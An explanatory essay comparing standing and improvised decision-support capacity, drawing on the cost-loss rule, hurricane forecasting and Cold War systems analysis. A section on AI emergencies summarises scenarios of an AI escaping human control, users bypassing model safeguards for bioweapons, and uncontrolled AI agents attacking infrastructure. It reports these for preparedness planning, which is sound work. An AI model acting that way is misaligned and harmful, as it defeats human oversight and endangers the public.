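# Decision-support capacity built before crises and capacity improvised during them

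## What decision support consists of and why its timing is disputed

Decision support is the data, models, people and procedures that turn evidence into advice for someone who must make a choice. A governor relies on it when deciding whether to evacuate a coast, as does a health minister when deciding whether to close schools. The US National Weather Service, which advises emergency managers, defines its own version as "relevant information and interpretative services" that enable its partners' decisions when weather directly affects lives and livelihoods. The definition includes interpretation because officials cannot act on a chart they cannot read. The dispute over timing is about which parts of decision support must exist before a crisis begins and which parts people can put together in the days that follow.

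Standing capacity is decision support that an organisation staffs, maintains and exercises before a given crisis begins, such as a flood-warning centre with a night shift. Improvised capacity is decision support that people assemble after the crisis has begun, usually from parts made for other purposes. An example is a group of physicists who adapt their software to model epidemics in the second week of an outbreak.

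Most real cases combine prepared and improvised capacity. In the United Kingdom, the government's emergency committee, COBR, convenes a Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) with members chosen to suit the event. SAGE is temporary, but it relies on standing groups, such as the pandemic influenza modelling group SPI-M, as well as ad hoc ones, such as SPI-B, which advises on behaviour (Institute for Government, *Government and academia*, 2026). Kendra and Wachtendorf (2006), in *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management*, reject the view, often held by emergency planners, that improvisation is a sign of failed planning. They observe that improvisation features in every disaster, and cite an earlier researcher's remark that an event which requires none is probably not a disaster. If they are right, one has to ask which parts of a government's decision support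 were prepared and which were improvised, rather than whether the government as a whole had prepared.

Standing capacity also decays. The UK's AI Council, set up in 2019, stopped meeting in 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation opened in 2018 with hopes of statutory status, but was renamed in 2024 and absorbed into a larger department in 2025. The Institute for Government accepts that some such reforms are sensible, but warns that constant reorganisation makes it harder to recruit and keep experts.

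### The six parts

Decision support has six parts: a data feed, models, trained people, a track record, a channel to the decision-maker, and an agreed decision threshold. A government may have some of them ready and lack the others.

The data feed is the regular supply of measurements. For example, a gauging station at Bahadurabad measures the flow of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, and the United Nations flood-relief scheme set out in *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* uses these measurements to decide when agencies should get ready.

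Models turn measurements into estimates of what is likely. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its weather model many times with small variations to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain that the share of runs in which an event occurs serves as its probability. If heavy rain falls in three runs out of ten, the forecast probability of heavy rain is 30%.

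Trained people, such as the members of SPI-M, run the models, notice when the output looks wrong and explain it to others. A track record is a public history of forecasts or advice scored against what happened. ECMWF routinely publishes its scores, and Palmer and Richardson report that, by one such measure, the potential economic value of its ensemble doubled in fifteen years.

The channel is the route by which findings reach the decision-maker, such as the one from SAGE to COBR. It requires more than an organisation chart. The Institute for Government wants standing bodies to have clear guidance on whom they advise, how they record disagreements and submit recommendations, and how those recommendations are tracked afterwards.

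An agreed decision threshold is the probability or severity at which an action is worth taking, ideally fixed in advance, as in the Bangladesh scheme. On 4 July 2020 forecasters gave a high probability of severe flooding on the Jamuna in the middle of the month, and the warning triggered the immediate release of $5.2 million, according to UNFPA, the UN's population agency. River forecasts reached the agreed triggers again on 4 July 2024, according to UN Bangladesh, and Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024) reported the payment three days later. The agencies had settled the trigger, the activities and the finance beforehand, so nobody had to raise the money that week or argue over whether the flood would be bad enough. A review of the scheme, *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?*, observes that a trigger makes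 action the default. It also found that the pilot was separate from the government's own planning.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a standard rule for where the threshold for acting should lie. It uses the cost of acting, C, the loss that acting avoids, L, and the probability of the harm, p. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) explains the rule through the fable of the shepherd boy. If the villagers run up the hill, they lose C in working time whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay, they lose L, part of the flock, when there is a wolf and nothing when there isn't.

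| | No harm comes | Harm comes |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Do not act | 0 | L |

Acting costs C for certain, while doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when pL > C, or equivalently when p > C/L.

Suppose a city can move stock and machinery out of a flood plain for 10 million, and a flood would otherwise destroy 100 million worth of them. The ratio of cost to loss, C/L, is 0.1, so the city should act whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 10%. At 30%, waiting costs 30 million on average, compared with 10 million for acting. At 5%, waiting costs 5 million on average, so the city should leave everything in place, even though it will lose 100 million one time in twenty.

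An official who follows this rule and acts whenever the probability stands at 11% will act for nothing about nine times in ten, and people who have evacuated needlessly nine times may not evacuate again. Roulston and Smith therefore model the public's compliance as depending on the rate of false alarms. The best threshold then depends on people's tolerance for false alarms as well as on C/L.

Palmer and Richardson use the same rule to measure what a forecasting system is worth. They give a value of 1 to a perfect oracle and a value of 0 to a decision-maker who knows only how often the event happens in the long run. A real system falls somewhere on that scale:

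value = (expense knowing only the long-run frequency − expense using the forecasts) ÷ (expense knowing only the long-run frequency − expense with perfect foresight)

If floods come on 5% of occasions, a city that knows only this figure never acts, because 5% is below its threshold, and it loses an average of 5 million per occasion. With perfect foresight, it would spend 10 million on one occasion in twenty, an average of half a million. A forecasting system that cut the average expense to 3 million would save 2 million of a possible 4.5 million, so its value would be about 0.44.

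On this measure, the form of a forecast matters a good deal. Palmer and Richardson compared ECMWF's single detailed forecast of rainfall over Europe in the summer of 2014, which gives a plain yes or no, with its ensemble, which gives a probability. The single forecast had no value for users whose cost-loss ratio was very low or very high. Governments facing a catastrophe often have a very low ratio, because the loss would be far larger than the cost of precaution, and they need to know whether the chance is nearer 1% or 5%.

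All six parts feed this one calculation. The data, models and people produce p, and the track record gives an outsider grounds for believing it. The channel carries p to someone with the authority to spend C, and the threshold is C/L. The threshold should be set before a crisis because somebody must put a number on L, which Palmer and Richardson allow to include human suffering, and few officials will want to begin that argument during a flood.

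### AI emergencies and epistemic AI

An AI emergency is a fast-moving situation, caused by an AI system or its misuse, in which officials or developers must act before the facts are settled. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Governments have begun to treat such events as disasters. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and one of its national technical committees issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

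Wasil and colleagues recommended that the US government write plans for particular scenarios, with "triggers" that determine when each plan takes effect, and rehearse the plans in regular drills. A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reported that there were still no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

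Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, give some idea of what officials would want to know. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, each with different players acting as the US president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that no one controls. The players found that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. An attack by China would be an act of war and might call for moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan, whereas a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The players wanted a way to analyse AI systems quickly and identify the source of an attack, as well as a detailed response plan written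 before the crisis. They were unsure how the government would get the analysis, since most of the people able to do it work for AI companies.

These exercises provide fairly weak evidence about demand for decision-support tools. Each lasted only two hours. According to the report, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Nobody tested whether the tools the players asked for would have improved their decisions.

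Some of that analysis might come from epistemic AI, meaning AI systems built to help people find out what is true, forecast and weigh options. Examples include forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers. *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls much the same thing "AI for epistemics". In an emergency, the most useful kind might be an assistant that reads incoming reports faster than any staff could and keeps a running account of what they imply.

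### The dispute over timing

Whether to build such tools now is part of an older question about when work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good, which Ord (2014) took up in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argued that people are nearsighted about the future. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to make out its shape, and the more likely it is that work on it will miss. He guessed that specific research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He also gave several reasons to start early. One was serial depth, meaning that some work has to be done in stages, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was less certain of this than of his other reasons, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead of a couple of years at most. When he wrote, surveyed experts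 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050. The case for waiting weakens as a danger gets closer, because nearsightedness is less of a problem and a two-year lead matters more.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue for starting now because deliberate effort can make a particular application arrive sooner, perhaps by weeks for the most profitable and by months or even years for those that few firms have reason to build. They accept that general progress in AI will bring many useful applications and that markets will supply most of the valuable ones soon after they become feasible, but they argue that markets have gaps and take time.

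Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a few weeks could matter here, though they would hardly matter for most technologies. When AI is improving fast, its capabilities can change a lot in a short time, and a small gain may change which of two capabilities arrives first. Suppose that AI able to help design a dangerous virus will exist in 24 months, and that a system able to spot the resulting outbreak early would take 27 months if left to the market. Speeding up the protective system by four months would bring it to month 23, before the threat. They add in a footnote that a tool must also come early enough for people to build other systems on top of it.

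The essay lists several ways to gain the time. Developers can collect data for the task and write tests that score performance on it. They can build scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work, and persuade companies and governments to set aside computing power. They can also work on obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as poor interfaces, lack of trust and institutions that are not ready to adopt the tool. A track record and a channel help to remove much the same obstacles. The essay bases its argument on reasoning about markets and technical progress, and gives no measured case in which a deliberate push changed which of two capabilities came first.

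The argument against building tools early is that they may be obsolete before anyone needs them, as happened to earlier translation software when deep learning arrived. Stronger AI may also make it easier to build tools late, because automated research would let anyone with enough computing power produce good ones quickly. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes much of this argument.

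Much then depends on which of the six parts take calendar time that computing power cannot shorten. Writing software to read a data feed may soon take an afternoon, but building a record of forecasts over ten hurricane seasons takes ten years. Forethought suggests a partial workaround for AI, which is to train a model only on material from before some past date and then test it on questions about what happened afterwards. It is less clear whether a minister would trust a record made that way, or how long that trust would take to form. Evidence about trust between people is available from earlier crises, including some in which advisers had known the decision-makers for years and others in which they had met them that week.

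## Hurricane forecasting, built over decades and tested every season

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami forecasts tropical cyclones, the rotating storms that form over warm seas, in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Most of its decision-support capacity is built before a crisis. The aircraft, models, staff and rules for issuing warnings are in place before the season's first storm forms, and many of the officials who rely on its forecasts have done so for years.

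The United States built this capacity over more than a century, often in response to disasters. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, trace official forecasts to the late 1800s, when the Weather Bureau relied on coastal stations and ships. Aircraft and radar improved detection after the Second World War. Destructive hurricanes in 1954 and 1955 led Congress to create a research project, which later joined a warning office and an aircraft unit to form the NHC. Computer models and satellites brought large improvements after 1970. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 killed at least 5,200 people and did $229 billion in damage, Congress required NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, to set up the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project (HFIP) in 2007. The project aimed to halve average errors in track and wind speed within ten years. Its budget from 2009 to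 2019 was about $250 million.

### One forecast, from observation to evacuation

Hurricane Isaias came ashore at Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm on the 1-to-5 wind-speed scale. Forecasts for such a storm start with observations from satellites, aircraft, buoys and other surface instruments. Forecasting still involves some improvisation. In September 2025 two storms, Humberto and Imelda, threatened to interact, which made Imelda's path very uncertain. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* describes how crews flew a research jet around both storms on the same flight for the first time, to get more data into the models. They could do so because the jet and its crews were already on call.

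The observations go into computer models. Physical models, such as the US Global Forecast System (GFS), start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern it, which takes a supercomputer. AI models start from the same conditions but apply relationships learned from decades of past weather, and they run much faster. Forecasters also use consensus models, which combine the results of several other models. One of these, HCCA, weights each component model by its past performance and is designed to correct that model's biases.

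Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the physical and AI models disagreed about Isaias. The physical models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would strike nearer Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models correctly favoured a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. The main physical ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late. An official in Destin who relied only on those ensembles would have expected the worst of the storm to miss the town and thought there was another day to prepare.

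Forecasters have about three hours to settle such disagreements. If a forecast cycle begins at noon Coordinated Universal Time, the advisory is due at 3 p.m. The GFS run that uses the noon observations isn't ready until about 4 p.m., so forecasters take the run from six hours earlier and shift it to match the storm's actual position and strength at noon.

NHC forecasters also try not to overreact to each new model run, and they knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. Models can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, and a county cannot start and stop an evacuation each time. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026. Google DeepMind's AI model had the most accurate track forecast overall, but its early forecasts jumped around, while the NHC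 moved its own forecast gradually eastward.

The resulting advisory gives the storm's expected track, strength and size. To make the cone shown on television maps, forecasters draw a circle around each predicted position, large enough to contain two-thirds of the NHC's official forecast errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle has a radius of 62 nautical miles at two days and 200 at five days. The NHC issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds on a coast, and a warning about 36 hours before.

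State and local officials then decide whether to order evacuations. A federal group, the Hurricane Liaison Team, puts them in touch with NHC scientists who can explain the forecast. Okaloosa County, which includes Destin, declared a local state of emergency at 5 p.m. on 7 October, while Isaias was still a tropical storm, according to Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias* (2026). By 9 October, people were evacuating and shelters were open across the region, according to WFLA Orlando's *Evacuations and Shelters Open Across Northwest Florida as Isaias Approaches* (2026). In Navarre Beach, some homeowners followed the orders, while others told reporters they would stay, according to WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026).

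### How the NHC scores its forecasts

After each season, NHC staff compare every official forecast with the "best track", a reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines track error as the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each). Intensity error is the size of the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speed, in knots (1.15 miles per hour each), whether the forecast was too high or too low.

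Some storms are much easier to forecast than others, so a small error does not necessarily show skill. The NHC therefore compares its track forecasts with those of CLIPER5, a simple "no-skill" model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms but no data on the current atmosphere. It uses a similar model as the baseline for intensity forecasts.

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

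In the Atlantic in 2025, CLIPER5's two-day forecasts were off by an average of 190.6 nautical miles, and the official forecasts by 53.4. The official forecasts therefore had a skill of 72%, meaning their average error was 72% smaller than CLIPER5's.

The baseline matters most in an unusual year. Official intensity errors two days ahead averaged 13.7 knots in 2025, up 37% on the previous five years. The storms were harder to forecast, however, and the baseline's errors rose by 40%, so the official forecasts' skill relative to the baseline increased slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

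To keep the comparison fair, the NHC also compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, and it does not replace the original forecast in the scores when it issues an updated advisory between the regular times. The best track is a weaker part of the scoring, because the NHC's own staff draw it up and smooth it by judgement. It can differ from a storm's precise position by 5 to 10 miles or more, which matters little for a five-day forecast that is off by 160 miles but more for a 12-hour forecast that is off by 20.

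Outsiders can also check the results, since the National Hurricane Center publishes a database of individual Atlantic forecast errors going back to 1970. Forecasters issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, well below the long-term average of about 325, and most of them covered several lead times. No one preparing for AI emergencies gets nearly that much feedback each year.

### The long-run record and the 2025 season

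Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in hurricane track forecasts made one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, and errors at four and five days by 60–70%. Intensity errors have fallen only modestly. In the eastern North Pacific, 2025 was one of the National Hurricane Center's most accurate seasons for track forecasts, although the long decline in track errors there had leveled off in recent years.

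At every lead time, Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were better than the 2020–2024 average, and intensity forecasts were worse.

| Average official error, Atlantic | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 2025 (nautical miles) | 32.6 | 53.4 | 85.2 | 162.0 |
| Track, 2020–2024 | 34.3 | 58.7 | 89.8 | 185.4 |
| Intensity, 2025 (knots) | 9.2 | 13.7 | 15.8 | 20.4 |
| Intensity, 2020–2024 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 13.6 |

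Intensity forecasts did poorly mainly because of rapid intensification, which the NHC defines as a rise of at least 30 knots in maximum winds within 24 hours. There were 23 such episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about a tenth of all forecasts. Hurricane Erin's winds rose by 75 knots in a day, according to Reinhart. The NHC missed both of its official two-day targets for the year. Its track error was 53.4 nautical miles against a target of 52, and its intensity error was 13.7 knots against a target of 10.

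### What better forecasts are worth

More accurate forecasts are useful only if people act on them. Molina and Rudik tried to measure the monetary benefit of these improvements, using the 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States between 2005 and 2022.

Nobody records most of what people do before a storm, such as boarding up windows or moving vehicles to higher ground, so the value of forecasts cannot be measured directly. Molina and Rudik instead infer it from what happens when forecasts are wrong. Suppose equally strong winds hit two similar counties, one with an accurate forecast and the other with a forecast that was much too low. If the second county suffers more damage, it is probably because people there prepared less.

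They rebuilt the official wind forecasts for each county from one to three days before landfall. They then compared counties within the same state and storm, adjusting for the actual wind and rain and for lasting differences between counties, such as distance from the coast.

Counties with forecast winds above 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) received $36 million more in federal protective spending than counties with forecasts below 5 metres per second. Damage in a county was $47 million higher when the forecast was 4–6 metres per second too low than when it was accurate, and more than $220 million higher when it was 8–10 metres per second too low.

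Large errors therefore cost disproportionately more than small ones, and Molina and Rudik model the extra cost as rising with the square of the error. If β is the cost of each unit of squared error and σ is the standard deviation of the forecast errors, the average cost of an error is roughly βσ², and a small reduction in σ saves 2σβ per unit. In counties that experienced hurricane-force winds, β was about $5.5 million and σ averaged 1.4 metres per second, so the saving is 2 × 1.4 × $5.5 million, or about $15 million per county per hurricane, for each metre per second taken off σ.

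The formula also accounts for the cost of preparing, but only by assuming that people already choose the level of protection that minimises their expected total cost. This extends the cost-loss rule from whether to act to how much to do. The assumption is strong, since households may have little idea what their precautions are worth.

Finally, Molina and Rudik estimated what would have happened if forecasts had kept improving at their pre-2007 rate. Errors in wind speed forecasts fell by about 0.4% a year before 2007 and by about 3% a year afterwards. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they find that the faster improvement cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. By that estimate, the savings for one average hurricane were about eight times HFIP's budget for 2009–2019.

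In the original 2024 version, Molina and Rudik also found a saving of 19%, but valued it differently, at $5 billion per hurricane. That version's abstract described the sample as major hurricanes, which may explain some of the difference.

The study gives good evidence that forecasts change what people do and that better ones save money. It gives weaker evidence about HFIP itself, because other advances in computing and observation might have sped up progress after 2007 anyway. A chart in NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* shows that errors had stopped falling steeply by about 2013 and then ranged from roughly 9 to 13 miles per hour. NOAA, which has an interest in the answer, funded the research.

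Forecasts that were too high led to slightly less damage, but Molina and Rudik argue that the NHC should not exaggerate, since needless precautions cost money and repeated false alarms may erode trust. A newer economic model by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson, described by FIU News, is meant to include the costs of injuries, evacuations and the long-term consequences of forecast errors.

### A new AI model in an old institution

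In June 2025 Google DeepMind launched a website of experimental cyclone forecasts and announced in *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) that it was working with the National Hurricane Center. Its model generated 50 scenarios for a storm, up to 15 days ahead, according to PreventionWeb. By the end of that season it was the best single model for Atlantic track forecasts over the first three days, and it also beat the official forecast.

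The model's average track error was 16% smaller than the NHC's at two days and 18% smaller at three, on the Atlantic forecasts that both made. The NHC was slightly better at five days. In the eastern North Pacific, the model's advantage was largest at the longer lead times, reaching 27% at four days. The two were roughly equal in accuracy on Atlantic intensity.

The model was again the most accurate for track in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the NHC's, Local 10 reported, using figures compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. It was still ahead after Isaias in October. For intensity, it was about as accurate as the official forecast, but HCCA was more accurate than both.

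In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett urged the public to focus on the official forecast because it was more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The case for consistency still holds, but the NHC's own figures for 2025 contradict him on track accuracy. Forecasters had access to the DeepMind model and could have matched its accuracy more closely by following it. They had good reason not to, because this was its first live season and they could not know that it would do so well.

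New models usually take years to refine after they are introduced, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). DeepMind could move faster because much of what it needed already existed. *FAST-ML* (2026), a study that uses DeepMind's model as a benchmark, notes that the model's training data included decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from observations. DeepMind also used an archive of almost 5,000 past storms, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився передбачати траєкторію ураганів на добу раніше* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Meteorologists had been collecting these records long before anyone used them to train AI.

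Of the six parts of decision support, DeepMind had to supply only the model, and the NHC supplied much of the rest. NHC scientists helped to test the model before forecasters used it for real decisions, and Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning about the new AI tools and building trust in them. The scoring system already existed, so Cangialosi and colleagues could judge DeepMind's model by the same rules as every other model. Counties kept receiving the same advisories and warnings.

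That scoring also keeps forecasters from assuming that one AI model is as good as another. In 2025, the AI model from ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, predicted storm tracks well, but it greatly underestimated how strong storms would become, and its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple climatology. In August 2026 the developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three when tested on the 2025 season. An official looking at forecast maps from the two AI models could not easily have told which one to trust on wind speed.

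Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, was the model's best-known test. Weak steering winds made its path hard to predict. Four days before landfall, the NHC's track forecast for Jamaica was off by only 11 nautical miles, Reinhart reports. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the NHC predicted that it would reach 125 knots. It made landfall with 160-knot winds, but Jamaica had nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

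Google's *Ask a Scientist* credits the AI model with helping the NHC to issue that forecast, and claims that an extra day of warning allowed Jamaica to make life-saving preparations. The first claim is plausible, as Hogsett also recalled that the AI models indicated Melissa's likely track and intensity very early. But the NHC's intensity forecasts up to four days ahead were better than those of every model, including DeepMind's, so the forecasters also contributed. The second claim is harder to check. Preliminary figures show that Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica, but Google doesn't estimate how many would have died with a day's less warning.

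### Otis and Katrina

Even a well-tested forecasting system can badly underestimate a dangerous storm. In October 2023, Hurricane Otis grew from a tropical storm into a Category 5 hurricane in about a day and struck Acapulco, on Mexico's Pacific coast. Little more than a day before landfall, the National Hurricane Center expected it to arrive at around minimum hurricane strength. The main models also missed the rapid intensification, so combining them would not have helped.

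In June 2025 Hurricane Erick intensified rapidly before it reached southern Mexico, and the NHC again underestimated how much the storm would strengthen. This time the NHC had begun issuing advisories up to 72 hours before the storm was due to affect land, earlier than it ever had before. Erick came ashore as a Category 3 storm, and two people died in Mexico. The 2025 rankings don't show whether DeepMind's model would have done better, because it was not available for the first five storms of the Pacific season, including Erick, the fifth.

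Katrina, which devastated New Orleans and the Gulf Coast in August 2005, is the standard example of a good forecast followed by a poor response. Katrina did intensify more than expected just before landfall, and Molina and Rudik show that forecasts of its winds were much too low in some counties. Still, a committee of the US House of Representatives later found that officials had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall, but that the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans did not order a mandatory evacuation of the city until 19 hours before. A more accurate forecast might not have shortened that delay.

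Some of the later changes therefore involved the response. Before Katrina, presidents rarely declared an emergency ahead of a hurricane's landfall. They now do so much more often, which lets the federal government commit money to protective measures, such as evacuations and temporary flood barriers, while the storm is still at sea. The federal government typically pays after the hurricane by reimbursing state and local governments.

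## Cold War systems analysis and the crises of 1961 and 1962

Unlike hurricane forecasters, who find out within days whether they were right, the analysts who advised the US government on nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s never found out, because the war they studied did not take place. They were otherwise well prepared, with secret data, permanent staff and, by 1961, jobs in the Pentagon. The crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 tested how much of this preparation could reach a president who had to decide quickly.

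### From convoys to RAND

The analysts' methods came from the Second World War, when British scientists began to study military operations by counting what had happened and looking for patterns, which they called operational research. In December 1941 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, made the physicist Patrick Blackett its chief adviser on the subject. The war was more than two years old, so this capacity was improvised. Blackett recruited scientists from other work and used records that the navy already kept.

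One of the best-known results from Blackett's group concerned the size of convoys, the groups of merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic under naval escort. Blackett came to the question while measuring how well warships and aircraft protected convoys, according to a book review from the Naval Submarine League. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare reports that, over two years, convoys of fewer than forty ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them, while larger convoys averaged 54 and lost 1.1%. That comes to about 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so large convoys lost no more ships than small ones.

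Part of the explanation is geometric: escorts guard a convoy's perimeter, which grows more slowly than the number of ships inside it. A convoy with four times as many ships, spaced the same way, covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter, so twice as many escorts can guard it equally well. A submarine that got past the escorts also had a limited number of torpedoes, however many targets it found.

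Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist larger convoys, so his group gathered more evidence before he recommended them. He also asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to cross in. The Admiralty took his advice and losses fell sharply, although radar, codebreaking and long-range aircraft were also improving.

Lieutenant-Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, had analysed the defence of convoys mathematically during the First World War. The navy printed his conclusions early in 1918 and ignored them, according to The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*. Unlike Appleyard, Blackett held a senior post from which he could press his findings on the people who set the size of convoys.

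After the war General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, wanted civilian scientists to keep advising the service. In March 1946 the Army Air Forces paid the Douglas Aircraft Company to house a group of them, called Project RAND, which became an independent non-profit corporation two years later. Edward Paxson, who led the group's first big study of an air campaign against the Soviet Union, called his work systems analysis to distinguish it from wartime operational research. Blackett had asked how to make better use of existing ships, whereas RAND's analysts asked which aircraft, bases and defences to buy for a war that might come years later, against an enemy who would adapt to their choices.

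### The bomber basing study

The most famous systems analysis began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters, asked RAND some questions, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), examined where the Strategic Air Command (SAC) should base its nuclear bombers between 1956 and 1961.

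Most of SAC's force would consist of about 1,600 medium-range B-47s. Under the plan RAND started from, these aircraft would spend peacetime mainly on 30 bases in the United States and fly to about 70 overseas bases once war began. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the main Soviet targets were at least 3,300 miles from the American bases. The overseas bases were close enough to the Soviet Union to solve the range problem, but this also put them within easy reach of Soviet bombers.

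Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four alternatives by the total cost of destroying a fixed set of Soviet targets while Soviet aircraft attacked the American bases. They first estimated how many bombers had to get through to destroy, for example, 80% of a set of industrial targets. They then added the bombers that Soviet fighters would shoot down and those that Soviet bombs would destroy on the ground. Finally, they priced the whole force, including its tankers, bases and defences.

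| Base system | Distance to targets | Risk on the ground | Cost of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Short | Very high | Moderate under a light attack, high under a heavy one |
| Overseas bases farther back | Long | Nearly as high | The worst overall |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | Very long | Low, given warning | High |
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | Very long | Low, given warning | The lowest |

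A precaution that seems too expensive on purchase price alone can be worthwhile by this measure. In one comparison, better defences for the overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought by 30%, but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35%. The share of bombers surviving must therefore have doubled, since 1.3 ÷ 0.65 = 2.

Extending a B-47's radius to 3,600 miles by refuelling it in the air tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. Building and supplying a refuelling base overseas added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers. A bomber would spend two or three hours at a base near enemy territory, and there would be many more bases than the traffic required, so Soviet planners would have trouble catching many bombers on the ground.

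The team also varied the strength of the Soviet attack, because nobody knew how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956. The advanced overseas system cost less than the air-refuelled one when 30 bombs fell on SAC's bases, but just as much when 120 did. The ground-refuelled system was the cheapest in both cases, and its cost changed relatively little. The study's best feature is probably that its recommendation did not depend on a correct forecast of Soviet bomb production, which American intelligence could not provide.

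Bombers in the United States were at risk too. A surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75–85% of the medium bombers there, but with adequate warning the loss would be under 20%. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore proposed an agreed threshold for evacuation. Radar stations would continuously count unidentified aircraft, and an unusual number would automatically send SAC's crews into the air. They wanted a lower threshold than the one for a full air-defence alert, which would disrupt civilian life, and suggested a level at which false alarms would cause two or three evacuations a year. These false alarms would do SAC little harm and would give the crews practice, whereas a coastal town gains much less from an unnecessary evacuation.

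RAND briefed its results widely in the Air Force before the full report appeared in April 1954, and by then the service had already adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium bombers. It eventually moved towards refuelling in the air, which Wohlstetter and colleagues had rejected as too expensive. The study could show which system was the best buy for a given budget, but Air Force leaders expected the government to pay for the tankers, and General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC, thought he could get a bigger budget. LeMay also wanted long-range B-52s that did not depend on foreign bases, and Soviet hydrogen bombs made the refuelling bases look more vulnerable.

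Its warning about surprise attack remained influential for longer. In the 1956 follow-up, RAND recommended some fifty protective measures, at a cost of about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence. RAND also complained that even high-level war games had been falsely reassuring, because they assumed there would be warning of an attack. In these games, the Soviet Union devastated the United States but SAC still struck back. A sensible attacker would have flown around or under the radar. The Air Force later kept some of its bombers on ground alert and put missiles in underground silos.

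### Enthoven's office in the Pentagon

RAND could advise the Air Force but could not decide what the Army, Navy and Air Force each received. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in January 1961, wanted to make those choices himself and hired RAND economists to help. Charles Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller, and Alain Enthoven built up the staff that became the Office of Systems Analysis. According to *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of Enthoven's later book, the office's task was to work out how many weapons the country needed and how good they had to be, given their purpose and cost.

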